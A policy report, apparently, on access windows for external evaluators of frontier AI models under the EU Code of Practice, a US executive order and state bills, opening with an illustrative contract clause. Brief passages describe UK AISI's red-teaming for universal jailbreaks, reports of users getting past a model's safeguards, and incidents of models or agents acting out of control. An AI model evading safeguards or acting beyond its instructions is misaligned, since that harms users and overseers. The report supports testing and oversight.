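1. **Start.** The window opens on the first business day on which the Evaluator can use everything in Schedule A. That day counts as day one. The Evaluator must report any missing item within one business day.
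2. **Length.** The Developer will not release the Model until the Evaluator has had at least 20 business days of access, including at least 10 with the Release Candidate. For a Minor Update, 10 business days with the Release Candidate are enough.
3. **Changes.** If the Developer trains the Release Candidate further or replaces it, the 10 days start again. If the Developer changes only the tools, scaffold or safeguards, the Evaluator gets at least five business days with the new configuration.
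4. **Working access.** The Developer will answer the Evaluator's questions within two business days. Each business day on which an answer is overdue, or access falls below Schedule A, extends the window by one business day.
5. **More time.** These periods are minimums. If the Evaluator asks for more time and gives reasons, the Developer will reply in writing within two business days.
6. **Urgent release.** The Developer may release the Model early only to reduce a serious and immediate risk of harm, and only to the users needed for that purpose. Competition is not a ground. A named executive will give written reasons, and the Evaluator will receive its remaining days after release. The Developer will withdraw the Model if the findings show that its risks outweigh the harm it prevents.
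7. **Publication.** The Developer has three business days to identify confidential information of the kinds listed in Schedule B. It may not change or block conclusions about risk. After release, the Evaluator may always publish the dates and conditions of its access and say whether it had enough time.
8. **Breach.** If the Developer releases the Model early in breach of this clause, it will state the number of missing days in the system card, provide those days immediately after release, and pay the sum in Schedule C to an independent research fund.
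9. **Definitions.** "Release" means the first availability to anyone outside the Developer other than evaluators. "Release Candidate" means the version that the Developer intends to release and has identified as such in writing. "Minor Update" means a model that the Evaluator has agreed in writing is a small step beyond the last model it fully evaluated. "Business day" means a weekday that is not a public holiday where either party is based.

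## The European standard of twenty business days

The figure of 20 business days appears in the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed. The chapter applies to developers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", the AI Act's category for the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model is in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single calculations). *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) sets out ten commitments for these developers and leaves the details of testing to an appendix.

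### What the wording requires

Appendix 3 governs the evaluations in the full risk assessment that signatories must complete before they put a model on the EU market. Quicker tests during training don't have to meet the same standard. Under Appendix 3.4, a signatory must give its evaluation teams access, information, time, computing power, staff and engineering support. The time must be enough to "competently design and/or adapt, debug, execute, and analyse" the evaluations, and must suit the risk, the method and the method's novelty. The appendix gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of a period appropriate for most risks and methods.

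Signatories commit to providing appropriate time, and the Code gives 20 business days as an example. A signatory that allows 12 days for a routine test has therefore not automatically broken its commitment. Calling the 20 days "a minimum" is fair shorthand for what the Code expects in most cases, but it overstates what signatories have promised.

The example still matters somewhat because the word "most" makes 20 business days or more the normal case, so a developer that gives less should be able to explain why its evaluation is unusual. The glossary also defines "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary" for assessing or reducing systemic risk. Under that definition, the example implies that most evaluations need at least 20 business days. A developer could reply that the definition was meant for methods rather than lengths of time, and cite a recital under which scrutiny should be proportionate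 to the risk. An evaluator could cite a different recital, under which the text should be interpreted to serve the purpose of assessing and reducing risk.

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) suggests how officials might settle such a dispute. It interprets Commitment 8, on who manages risk inside a company, by its ordinary meaning, the surrounding text and its purpose. It also applies proportionality and *effet utile*, the EU principle of preferring a reading that gives a rule practical effect. Under the same approach, the ordinary meaning of Appendix 3.4 favours the developer, but its purpose favours the evaluator. The most defensible reading is probably that 20 business days is a default from which a developer can depart with good reason.

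The example of 20 business days in Appendix 3.4 covers both the developer's own staff and independent external evaluators. Read alone, Appendix 3.4 seems to be about staff, and the chapter's reporting rules link it to "internal model evaluation teams". But Appendix 3.5 requires signatories to give independent external evaluators adequate time "pursuant to Appendix 3.4". Appendix 3.5 also mentions a separate period of 20 business days, but only as an example of how long a developer might advertise for evaluators.

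The 20 days also cover the whole evaluation, not just access to the model. They include design work that can start before the evaluator has the model and analysis that can continue after access ends. The appendix gives no starting point and reserves none of the days for the release candidate. A developer could therefore count a week of preparation towards the 20 days, which is one reason for a contract to define its own access window.

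Besides the example, an evaluator can cite the Code's requirement that signatories make sure evaluations are scientifically rigorous and use state-of-the-art elicitation. The glossary's illustrations of rigour include rerunning evaluations under different conditions and inspecting in detail what the model did. In the schedule set out earlier, windows of five or ten days left little or no time for elicitation. An evaluator that had to skip this work can argue that the evaluation fell short of the Code's standard, whatever the right number of days is.

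### When a model is "similarly safe"

Signatories need external evaluators for each systemic risk, and the Code names four that they must always consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Under the first exemption, a developer can skip external evaluation of a risk if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model with regard to that risk.

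To qualify, the developer must not foresee any materially different way for the harm to happen, or know of any difference between the new model and the reference model in design, abilities or safeguards that could materially raise the risk. The new model must also score no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, although the developer may ignore small increases that don't materially raise the risk.

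The reference model does not need to have had an external evaluation. The developer can use a model that has been through the Code's full assessment. It can also use any model that was on the market before the Code was published in July 2025, as long as it knows enough about the model and has no other reason to think the risks are unacceptable. OpenAI's o3, for example, went on sale three months before publication.

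A flagship model that clearly beats its predecessor at hacking should not qualify for the cyber exemption. The exemption suits smaller or cheaper versions of existing models, for which four weeks of outside testing would often be a waste. Modest updates are the difficult cases. METR needed two weeks to conclude that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a small step beyond GPT-5, posed a low risk in the areas METR had considered. Under the exemption, OpenAI could have compared the two models itself, using lightweight benchmarks, and offered evaluators no window. Benchmarks that both models nearly solve would make the exemption easier to claim, since they hide improvements.

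A developer probably can't use the exemption for a long series of models, each compared with the one before. A model that relied on the exemption has skipped part of the full assessment, so it should not count as a reference for the next one, though the Code has no explicit rule on this. If a reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the skipped work. By then, customers may have been using the exempted model for months.

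A "similarly safe" model is also exempt from the part of Measure 3.5 of the Code that covers access after release. For other models, signatories must give an adequate number of external evaluators free access to the most capable released version, its reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. Developers may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally can't delay publication for more than 30 business days. These publication terms are better than those METR had for GPT-5.6 Sol.

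### When nobody qualified is available

The second exemption applies when a signatory searches early, promptly notifies the evaluators it has identified, and still fails to appoint a qualified one. It can then release the model without an external evaluation, but it must take the extra uncertainty into account when deciding whether the model's risks are acceptable.

Qualified evaluators need expertise in the risk being evaluated, experience with model evaluations, good information security and an agreement to protect confidential information. They must also be independent of the developer, including financially. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* presents the results of a workshop on these qualifications. Strict requirements protect the quality of an evaluation, but they also make it easier for a developer to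 say that no evaluator met them.

A shortage could also result from the developer's own terms. Suppose the developer offers a biology evaluator four days, and the evaluator declines because it can't do competent work in that time, so the developer appoints no one. Excusing the developer would be perverse, since Appendix 3.5 requires it to offer adequate time, and a purposive reading of the exemption should rule this out. But the exemption does not expressly require the developer to have offered adequate time. An evaluator that turns down a short window should therefore do so in writing, stating how many days it needed and when it was free.

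A developer that advertised for evaluators for 20 business days and then allowed 20 more for testing, as in the Code's examples, would have to start at least eight weeks before launch. It can advertise before the model is ready, so the search need not delay the release.

A signatory that claims either exemption must justify it in a report to the Commission's AI Office, due only when the model goes on the market. The report must also describe the access and resources that external evaluators received, unless the evaluators tell the AI Office directly. If the AI Office believes the signatory is acting in good faith, it can accept a shorter interim report and wait up to 15 business days for the rest. The interim report must explain why the signatory decided to release the model, including how any external findings influenced that decision, but it can omit the description of access and the justification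 for an exemption. The AI Office may therefore not learn until three weeks after launch that there was no access window.

### How the text developed

Independent experts wrote the Code in several drafts. The first came out in November 2024, and the Commission published the final version in July 2025. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025) left out key performance indicators (KPIs), or measurable targets, and said not to expect any in the final version. A fixed number of testing days would have worked much like a KPI, so it makes sense that the final Code gives the number only as an example. The third draft had 16 commitments for developers of the most advanced models, compared with ten in the final version.

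METR's template for company safety frameworks reflects other changes. An older version, apparently based on the third draft, has sections on "safely derived models" and "independent external assessors". The August update (METR, 2025), made after the final Code came out, instead refers to "similarly safe or safer models" and has a section on "adequate model evaluation resources". Section headings are weak evidence, but the exemption's new name suggests that a model no longer had to be derived from the one it was compared with.

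None of this shows when the 20-day figure was added to the text, or who asked for a longer or shorter period. A negotiator would need to compare the wording of each draft and the responses to it before presenting the figure as a compromise between developers and evaluators.

### From a voluntary code to a fine

The Code is voluntary, but the law behind it, Article 55 of the AI Act, requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them and to assess and reduce the risks. Article 55 sets no number of days. According to *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a European Commission page, the Commission and the AI Board have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance, and signatories can expect less paperwork and more legal certainty. However, following the Code is not conclusive proof of compliance.

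| Developer | Position in September 2026 | What it has to show about testing |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral AI | Signed the Code | That it gave evaluators appropriate time, or that an exemption applied |
| xAI | Signed the Safety and Security chapter only | The same |
| Meta, DeepSeek | Not on the list of signatories | That its evaluations satisfy the AI Act by some other adequate means |

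A non-signatory has not committed to the 20 business days, but it can still cite the Code to defend its methods, and the AI Office can cite it to question them. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested that the chapter might serve as a minimum standard of practice and influence expectations outside Europe. If that happens, a non-signatory may still have to explain why it gave evaluators only four days. It would have more freedom than a signatory to argue that its own approach was good enough, though a signatory would know which standard it had to meet.

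The Act's duties have applied to new models since August 2, 2025, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains, but the Commission has only been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. It can now demand information, obtain access to models, require corrective measures and impose fines. According to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

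The fine is for breaching the AI Act, not for departing from an example in the Code. In a case about testing time, the Commission would have to argue that the developer's evaluations were too poor to satisfy Article 55, with the short window as part of the evidence. The case could be easier to make if the developer misreported the window. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that ignoring a binding request for information, or answering it inaccurately, can lead to a fine of the same size.

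The Commission can also test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models*, reports that this can happen before release. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* describes a regulation, in force since August 10, 2026, on how developers must provide access for these official evaluations and how the Commission selects experts. The institute does not list a minimum testing period among the subjects covered. An evaluator like METR or SecureBio gains nothing directly from this power unless the Commission appoints it.

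Official testing will probably be selective at first. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff just before enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The European Commission has described private "technical compliance dialogues" with developers as its "first tool of choice". A complaint about a short window is therefore more likely to lead to a dialogue than an immediate penalty.

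### Why a short window is not yet a breach

METR's window for GPT-5 is the only one with a published length that has reached 20 business days since the Commission published the Code, and only if the count runs to the model's release. OpenAI can't have arranged that window in response to the final text, because METR got access on July 10, 2025, the day the Code came out. Later windows with published lengths lasted two weeks or less. All of these models came from OpenAI or Anthropic, both signatories, so the Code has had no visible effect on published window lengths.

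This doesn't prove that either company broke its commitments. SecureBio's four business days with GPT-6 Astra are the strongest grounds for an investigation, because OpenAI released the model a month after the Commission gained its powers. The Commission would still have several questions to answer.

| Question | What SecureBio's four days show |
|---|---|
| Had the developer accepted the Code's standard? | OpenAI had signed the Code |
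| Did an exemption apply to biological risk? | Nothing |
| Did another qualified evaluator cover biological risk with more time? | Nothing |
| Did useful work before access count towards the evaluation? | Nothing |
| Was the time too short for the planned evaluation? | Probably, since SecureBio reduced its scope |

OpenAI would struggle to call Astra "similarly safe" for cyberattacks because it gave the model its own highest risk grade for them. But it could still have claimed the exemption for biological risk, which SecureBio evaluated. Another evaluator may also have had more time than SecureBio. The Code doesn't clearly require 20 days for every outside group that tests a model, and a developer could argue that some groups provided extra help and weren't part of its official external evaluation under Appendix 3.5.

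The AI Office should be able to answer most of these questions from OpenAI's report, but the public can't. Signatories only have to publish a summary, and only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The summary must describe results and safeguards in general terms, but it doesn't have to give the length of any access window.

### What the Commission has asked so far

On August 29, 2026, less than a month after its powers took effect, the AI Office sent its first binding requests for information. According to Mondaq, one set covered safety, security, monitoring after release and independent external evaluations. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said in October in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* that about ten companies with the most advanced models had received this set. They included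 OpenAI and Anthropic. Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reports that several Chinese companies also received binding requests.

Virkkunen said that evaluating these models had become harder and required expertise and enough time. The Commission had therefore sent the companies guidance on how to carry out external evaluations. TVN24 doesn't report whether the guidance mentions 20 business days. The guidance could matter a great deal, because the Code requires signatories to interpret the chapter in line with AI Office guidance. An evaluator negotiating with one of these companies should ask to see it.

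newmoney's *Η μάχη για την πρωτιά και ο κίνδυνος που ανησυχεί τις Βρυξέλλες* reports that Virkkunen has also said competition is so fierce that companies do not seem to spend enough time and resources on testing. This shows that the Commission regards testing time as a problem, but the remark is general and not a finding against any company.

In November, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information, this time about incidents in which their models had got out of control. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes questions about the number of incidents, their effects in the EU and the changes the companies had made, but none about how much time outside evaluators had. It also covers an open letter in which civil society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament urged EU leaders to ensure that evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal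 from the market followed the requests. This suggests that the Commission had so far only asked questions.

The letter also objected that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check these declarations. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) similarly complains that developers decide when to stop testing and that nobody compels them to disclose this as a decision. The Code partly addresses this by requiring signatories to keep track of key decisions in their risk assessments and show them to the AI Office on request. To check how much time evaluators had, the AI Office could ask for the date each one received the release candidate, the date access ended, and any request for more days that the developer refused.

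## Early access for the US government, and state audit laws

The best-known American figure for testing time is the 30 days in Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026. Unlike the EU's example of 20 business days, it is a maximum. It applies to the federal government's access to a model under a voluntary arrangement that does not include private evaluators.

### How 90 days became 30

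The order came about two months after Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. CNN saw a draft from May that gave the government 90 days to review such models. Gold's *Trump signs executive order asking for access to new AI models* reports that industry sources told CNN many companies wanted a shorter period because models develop so quickly. An early, unsigned draft would reportedly have made the review mandatory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

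Trump planned to sign the order on May 20 but postponed the ceremony a few hours before it began. He said he disliked parts of the text and that it "could've been a blocker" to AI development. A meeting of senior advisers and cabinet officials on June 1 helped push a new version through, and Trump signed it the next day with a period of 30 days instead of 90. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) quotes Politico's description of the change as "the AI industry's latest victory". Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* notes that press reports also described the length of the period as a major sticking point.

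These accounts describe a compromise over how long the government could delay a launch, and none of them connects the 30 days to an estimate of how long testing takes. The figure is therefore weak evidence that 30 days is enough. It does show that the White House thought a month of early access for the government would be acceptable to the industry. Thirty calendar days contain 20 to 22 weekdays, so a developer that allowed the full period would give about as much time as the EU's example.

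### What the order provides

The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several agencies 60 days to create two things. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) led the work.

The first was a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models, with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials. Because only cyber ability counts, a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was unremarkable at hacking would fall outside the order. The review is therefore no substitute for the work of an evaluator like SecureBio.

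The second was a voluntary framework that the agencies were to design with AI developers. Under it, a developer can ask the government whether a model qualifies, give the government access to a qualifying model, and help choose the "trusted partners" that will get the model early. The government can have access for "up to 30 days" before the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".

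The order sets out a stage of government access followed by a stage of access for trusted partners. It does not limit the length of the second stage or set a time for public release. Just Security points out that the text doesn't provide for government access 30 days before public release, though news reports often describe it that way. A developer could give the government a month, limit access to a few partners for another three months, and still follow the order.

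The order also rules out compulsion, since nothing in the relevant section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. A general clause near the end adds that the order creates no right enforceable against the United States "or any other person", so an evaluator could not use the order in court to demand access time from a developer.

### Where private evaluators stand

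As a ceiling in a voluntary framework, "up to 30 days" guarantees no time even to the government's own testers.

Private evaluators do not receive access in the first stage. Under the section on models, the government may share its assessments with outside researchers "as appropriate", but the section gives them no other role. The agencies were to write the framework with developers, and Just Security notes that the order mentions no other group.

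The phrase "other trusted partners" could even shorten an evaluator's access. The order doesn't define a trusted partner, though it describes partners' early access as a way to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure. If officials or a cautious developer treated METR or SecureBio as a trusted partner, the evaluator's access would begin only after the government's ended. If the launch date stayed the same, a month of government access would then shorten the evaluator's window by a month.

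But the government's 30-day window could also help evaluators, because a developer that has already agreed to wait loses no further time by letting a private evaluator use the model during the same period. An evaluator could ask for a clause under which its access starts no later than the government's. The developer would still have to supply a release candidate early enough.

### GPT-5.6 as a test case

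On June 26, 24 days after Trump signed the order and before the framework existed, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners. The company said it had previewed its plans and the model's capabilities to the government, which had asked for a limited release first. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this "bad news" and wrote that the company had planned an open launch. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* collects these statements.

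| Stage | What the order provides | What happened with GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Government access | Up to 30 days | OpenAI gave a preview of unstated length |
| Trusted partners only | No limit on length | From June 26 until at least July 8 |
| General release | No rule | Followed the government's reported approval |

The known delay fell in the second stage, where the order sets no limit. OpenAI's statement doesn't establish whether government testers could use the model themselves before June 26, or for how long. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) uses this launch to show that the start, extension and end of the government's period are undefined.

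The limited release partly benefited evaluators. SecureBio tested the biology safeguards only after that release began, but if evaluators find a weakness while only a few partners have the model, the developer can still improve the safeguards before the broad launch. However, nobody had promised evaluators this extra time. There were only seven US business days from June 26 to the day before the reported approval, since July 3 was a public holiday.

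Those seven days would count towards an evaluator's 20 days if its contract defined release as general availability. Under the stricter definition in the illustrative clause, the evaluator would have needed all 20 days before June 26. The stricter definition gives better protection, because trusted partners can also misuse a model or lose control of it.

### Whether the review is a licence in practice

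Anthropic's case is the strongest evidence that the review is not really voluntary. On June 12, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on the company's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, citing reports that people could get past Fable's safeguards and use it to create cybersecurity threats. The law firm HSF Kramer says Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply with an order to keep foreign nationals from using Fable. The company could not restrict the model to US citizens, so it switched off access worldwide. The department lifted the controls on June 30.

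Anthropic had already given the government a preview before release and worked with it to reduce the risks. HSF Kramer places that preview shortly after the June 2 order, and Anthropic released Fable to the public before June 12, so the preview probably lasted less than ten days. It is unclear what government testers did in that time or whether they tried to break the safeguards. The problem that led to the controls came up after launch, which is some evidence that a short preview can miss weaknesses in safeguards, though a longer preview might have missed this weakness too.

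The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that these events together amount to a licensing system, though it accepts that no single step created one. OpenAI agreed to limit its launch two weeks after seeing the government take a competitor's models off the market. The government also influenced who could use GPT-5.6 first and when everyone else could. The think tank worries that a president could use this power to favour one company, and wants Congress to require disclosure and court review of any restriction.

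De Mooy argues that the government lacks statutory authority to make companies hand over their models. An executive order can't create mandatory rules or penalties unless it enforces powers that a law already grants. Just Security similarly argues that the order invokes no statute and that courts would quickly block a permitting system without one.

Both sides can be right, because the order itself compels nobody, but export controls rest on separate laws, and a developer that refuses a request under the order may fear them. It is unsettled whether those laws authorize cutting off access to a finished model. Anthropic negotiated instead of suing, although a legal technology company called Legion has challenged the restrictions in court. No developer is known to have openly refused a review, so the claim that refusal would bring punishment remains an inference from Anthropic's case, though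 a reasonable one. A company with billions of dollars at stake might well act on it.

Even a real licence would not by itself guarantee an evaluator a minimum access window. The government could delay a launch for weeks without running any tests, or approve one after a day. A licensing law could require an outside evaluation of a stated length to be completed before approval, but neither the order nor the events of June created such a requirement.

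### The framework nobody can read

The agencies finished the framework by their August 1 deadline. The White House would not say what was in it, who had seen it, or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). It planned to discuss the framework with industry partners on August 4 (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). By early September, a coalition of groups from the left and right was asking for the framework to be published. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that the preview had largely left out open-source developers.

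On October 13 the framework was still secret. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists some of what remained unknown, including which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a restriction would matter a great deal to UK AISI, which depends on access from American companies, and could conflict with a British contract for 20 business days of access. A contract with a foreign evaluator should therefore require the developer to disclose any government restriction that would delay or prevent access.

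The framework may set a minimum period, say when that period starts, or give private evaluators a role, but evaluators can't rely on any of these without the text. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra a month after the agencies finished the framework, and SecureBio still got only four of the five agreed business days.

De Mooy accepts that some test methods should stay classified. She compares the review to older export rules, under which the government published the encryption strength or computing performance that triggered a control but kept its assessment methods secret. She wants the government to publish yearly figures on how many models it reviewed, how long each review took and how it ended. Publishing the durations would reveal little about the tests and would give negotiators their first official record of access times.

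Trump, who prefers the term "super intelligence" to AI, has since set up a Super Intelligence Force to recommend how the government should oversee the technology. It began work on October 4 and has 120 days, so its recommendations are due around February 1, 2027. According to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*, the force is considering mandatory reporting of incidents. The government would then learn about failures after they occur, but testers would not get more time before a launch.

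On October 16, three federal agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* lists independent external auditors among the preparations the agencies recommend. The White House accord of September 2026 also includes a voluntary promise to use an outside auditor or evaluator. An auditor of this kind checks whether a company's controls and response plans work, rather than measuring what a new model can do before its release.

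### Agreements with US CAISI

US CAISI tests models under separate agreements with developers. It announced the first two, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, and later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google Microsoft and xAI*. In May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. These provide for pre-deployment evaluations and other research, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

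None of the five agreements has a publicly known minimum testing period. The best evidence of how much time they provide in practice is that US CAISI had a week each with Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. The equal windows could reflect a standard term, but they could just as easily reflect Anthropic's launch schedule, so they don't show that US CAISI had a right to a week.

It is also unclear how these agreements fit with the executive order. The order puts the NSA in charge of deciding which models qualify and does not mention US CAISI, although the agencies had to consult US CAISI's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A developer could in principle give US CAISI a week for one set of tests and the NSA's group a month for another.

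The centre's position has weakened. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported in November that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing research. Two former officials said the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. The centre has a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. A team with that budget may struggle to make full use of a month's access when several companies launch models at once.

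De Mooy adds that a few days after Trump signed the order, the administration reportedly told the centre to stop publishing its model assessments. If the centre has also stopped disclosing the length of its tests, system cards, which developers write, may be the only public source for its access windows.

### State laws and bills in Congress

NPR reported in September 2026 that no law mandated third-party evaluation. If that was right, no US statute then in force guaranteed evaluators a minimum period for a required test. Pending bills, or laws yet to take full effect, could still include such a guarantee.

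The obvious places to look for such a duty are California's SB 813 and AB 1405, Illinois's SB 315, New York's RAISE Act and the federal FRONTIER Act bill. Their provisions on outside evaluation remain unverified, so the table leaves those answers open. A negotiator would need to check the current version of any of these before citing it as a source of guaranteed testing time.

| Text | Does it require outside evaluation? | Does it apply before release? | Does it set a minimum time? |
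|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | No, government access is voluntary | Yes, before release to trusted partners | No, it sets a maximum of 30 days |
| US CAISI agreements | They provide for it, but developers choose whether to sign | Yes | None publicly known |
| California SB 813 | Unverified | Unverified | Unverified |
| California AB 1405 | Unverified | Unverified | Unverified |
| Illinois SB 315 | Unverified | Unverified | Unverified |
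| New York RAISE Act | Apparently not, if NPR is right | Unverified | Unverified |
| Federal FRONTIER Act bill | Unverified | Unverified | Unverified |

The Center for American Progress mentions the FRONTIER Act and an AI Kill Switch Act as early attempts to address some of the problems it describes, which include the lack of clear rules for restricting a model. That problem is separate from how much time evaluators get. Another federal bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, would introduce independent audits and security testing for frontier systems, according to De Mooy. Its threshold is 10²⁶ floating-point operations, ten times the EU's. De Mooy doesn't specify when the audits would take place or how long they would last.

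In these texts, "audit" can mean testing the model or checking that a company followed its own safety plan. An auditor could do the second entirely from documents and interviews, without using the model. A bill might also regulate who may work as an auditor without requiring any developer to hire one.

An audit's timing matters as much as its content. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, began the limited release of GPT-5.6 in June and released GPT-6 Astra in September. An audit each December would have come after all three. It might still have improved the company's procedures for the next model, but it would not have given evaluators any time with these three before launch.

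A bill that requires testing before release could still leave the length of the access window open, with words such as "reasonable" or "sufficient". A regulator could then object to a very short window, but an evaluator facing a launch date would be little better off than under a vague contract.

California already has a frontier AI law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that how the state implements it will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad. Evaluators who want a statutory minimum therefore have reason to follow its implementation as well as the newer bills.

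## What developers say against longer windows, and the replies

Developers rarely argue in public against longer access windows. The closest they have come to a joint position is a Frontier Model Forum report on how its member companies use outside assessors. It sets no minimum period and describes developers as bringing in assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals", wording that a developer could use to justify either a four-day or a four-month window.

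Several of the other objections come from Charnock and colleagues, who describe the drawbacks of expanded access in order to answer them, because they want companies to expand it. These are researchers' accounts of what worries developers, so a negotiator should ask the company which objections it holds.

The industry has also conceded that good outside testing takes time. According to the Frontier Model Forum, assessments that outsiders design themselves "often require substantial time and resources", and reviews of a company's whole safety argument work best with "sufficient time for thorough analysis". miclchen quotes Anthropic calling its arrangements for Claude Sonnet 4.5 "fairly short notice".

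### What a delay would cost

The most obvious objection is that a longer window may delay the launch. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is a good test case because its window was so short. According to miclchen, UK AISI received the model on Monday, September 22, 2025, and Anthropic released it on September 29. If UK AISI had been entitled to 20 business days from first access, the earliest release date would have been October 20, three weeks after the actual release. Excluding US federal holidays from the count would have added one more day.

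A three-week delay can take away much of a leading model's time at the top. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmark scores into its Capabilities Index. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports Epoch's finding that the lead on this index has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks. If a rival's launch date stays the same, a company that holds back a leading model for three weeks loses about 43% of a typical lead.

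But Sonnet 4.5 was never in the lead. Epoch AI gives it a score of 146.85, below the 150.00 it gives GPT-5, which had been on sale since August 7. A three-week delay would have deprived Anthropic of sales and its customers of the model. Those losses matter, but time at the top of an index doesn't measure them.

For models that did lead, the harm from a delay would have varied a lot. Google's Gemini 3 Pro came out on November 18, 2025, and GPT-5.2 overtook it 23 days later, so a three-week delay would have left Gemini two days in first place. GPT-5 lost the lead after two months, but to GPT-5 Pro, another OpenAI model. Their scores differed by about half a point, far less than the uncertainty in either one. Both cases count as the end of a lead in the seven-week median, although only Google lost its place to a competitor.

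The delay also depends on when the developer first gives evaluators access to the model. The table applies a minimum window of 20 business days to four launches, counting from the first weekday of access and ignoring public holidays.

| Model | Evaluator | First access | Actual release | Earliest release with the floor | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | METR | July 10, 2025 | August 7 | August 7 | None |
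| GPT-5.5 | SecureBio | April 2, 2026 | April 23 | April 30 | 7 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Apollo Research | January 24, 2026 | February 5 | February 23 | 18 days |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | UK AISI | September 22, 2025 | September 29 | October 20 | 21 days |

The objection is weakest for GPT-5.5. SecureBio first got access 15 weekdays before the launch, but its access ended after six. OpenAI could have given it nine more weekdays without moving the release date.

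A later launch helps evaluators only if somebody reserves part of the extra time for them. When OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra, SecureBio still got a day less access than agreed.

### Models that are still changing

A developer can avoid most of the delay by providing the model earlier, but the early version may differ from the one it releases. The Frontier Model Forum says that open-ended outside assessments are most valuable on models that are deployed or about to be, because findings from earlier versions may reflect "development artifacts".

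OpenAI's own experience is a partial answer. *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), published by the company, describes how UK AISI began attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025 and continued through the launches of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. UK AISI therefore had at least nine weeks before GPT-5 came out. It had access to prototypes of the safeguards, helpful-only models and the reasoning of the AI monitors that watch for misuse. It looked for universal jailbreaks, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards in response, and UK AISI tested them again. The teams met about once a week.

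UK AISI filed more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Towards the end, finding a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and set off many alarms, so OpenAI would probably have noticed and banned a real attacker. This account comes from OpenAI, but it is good evidence that testing doesn't have to wait until the system stops changing, since UK AISI's findings prompted some of the changes. OpenAI concluded that ongoing collaborations can "yield more value than one-off pre-deployment evaluations".

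The objection is stronger for tests of what a model can do than for tests of its safeguards. A safeguard weakness that UK AISI found in May was useful because OpenAI could fix it before launch, but a hacking score from May could be wrong by August, as the large difference between two versions of o1-preview shows. The illustrative clause therefore reserves ten of the 20 days for the release candidate and lets the evaluator spend the rest on earlier versions.

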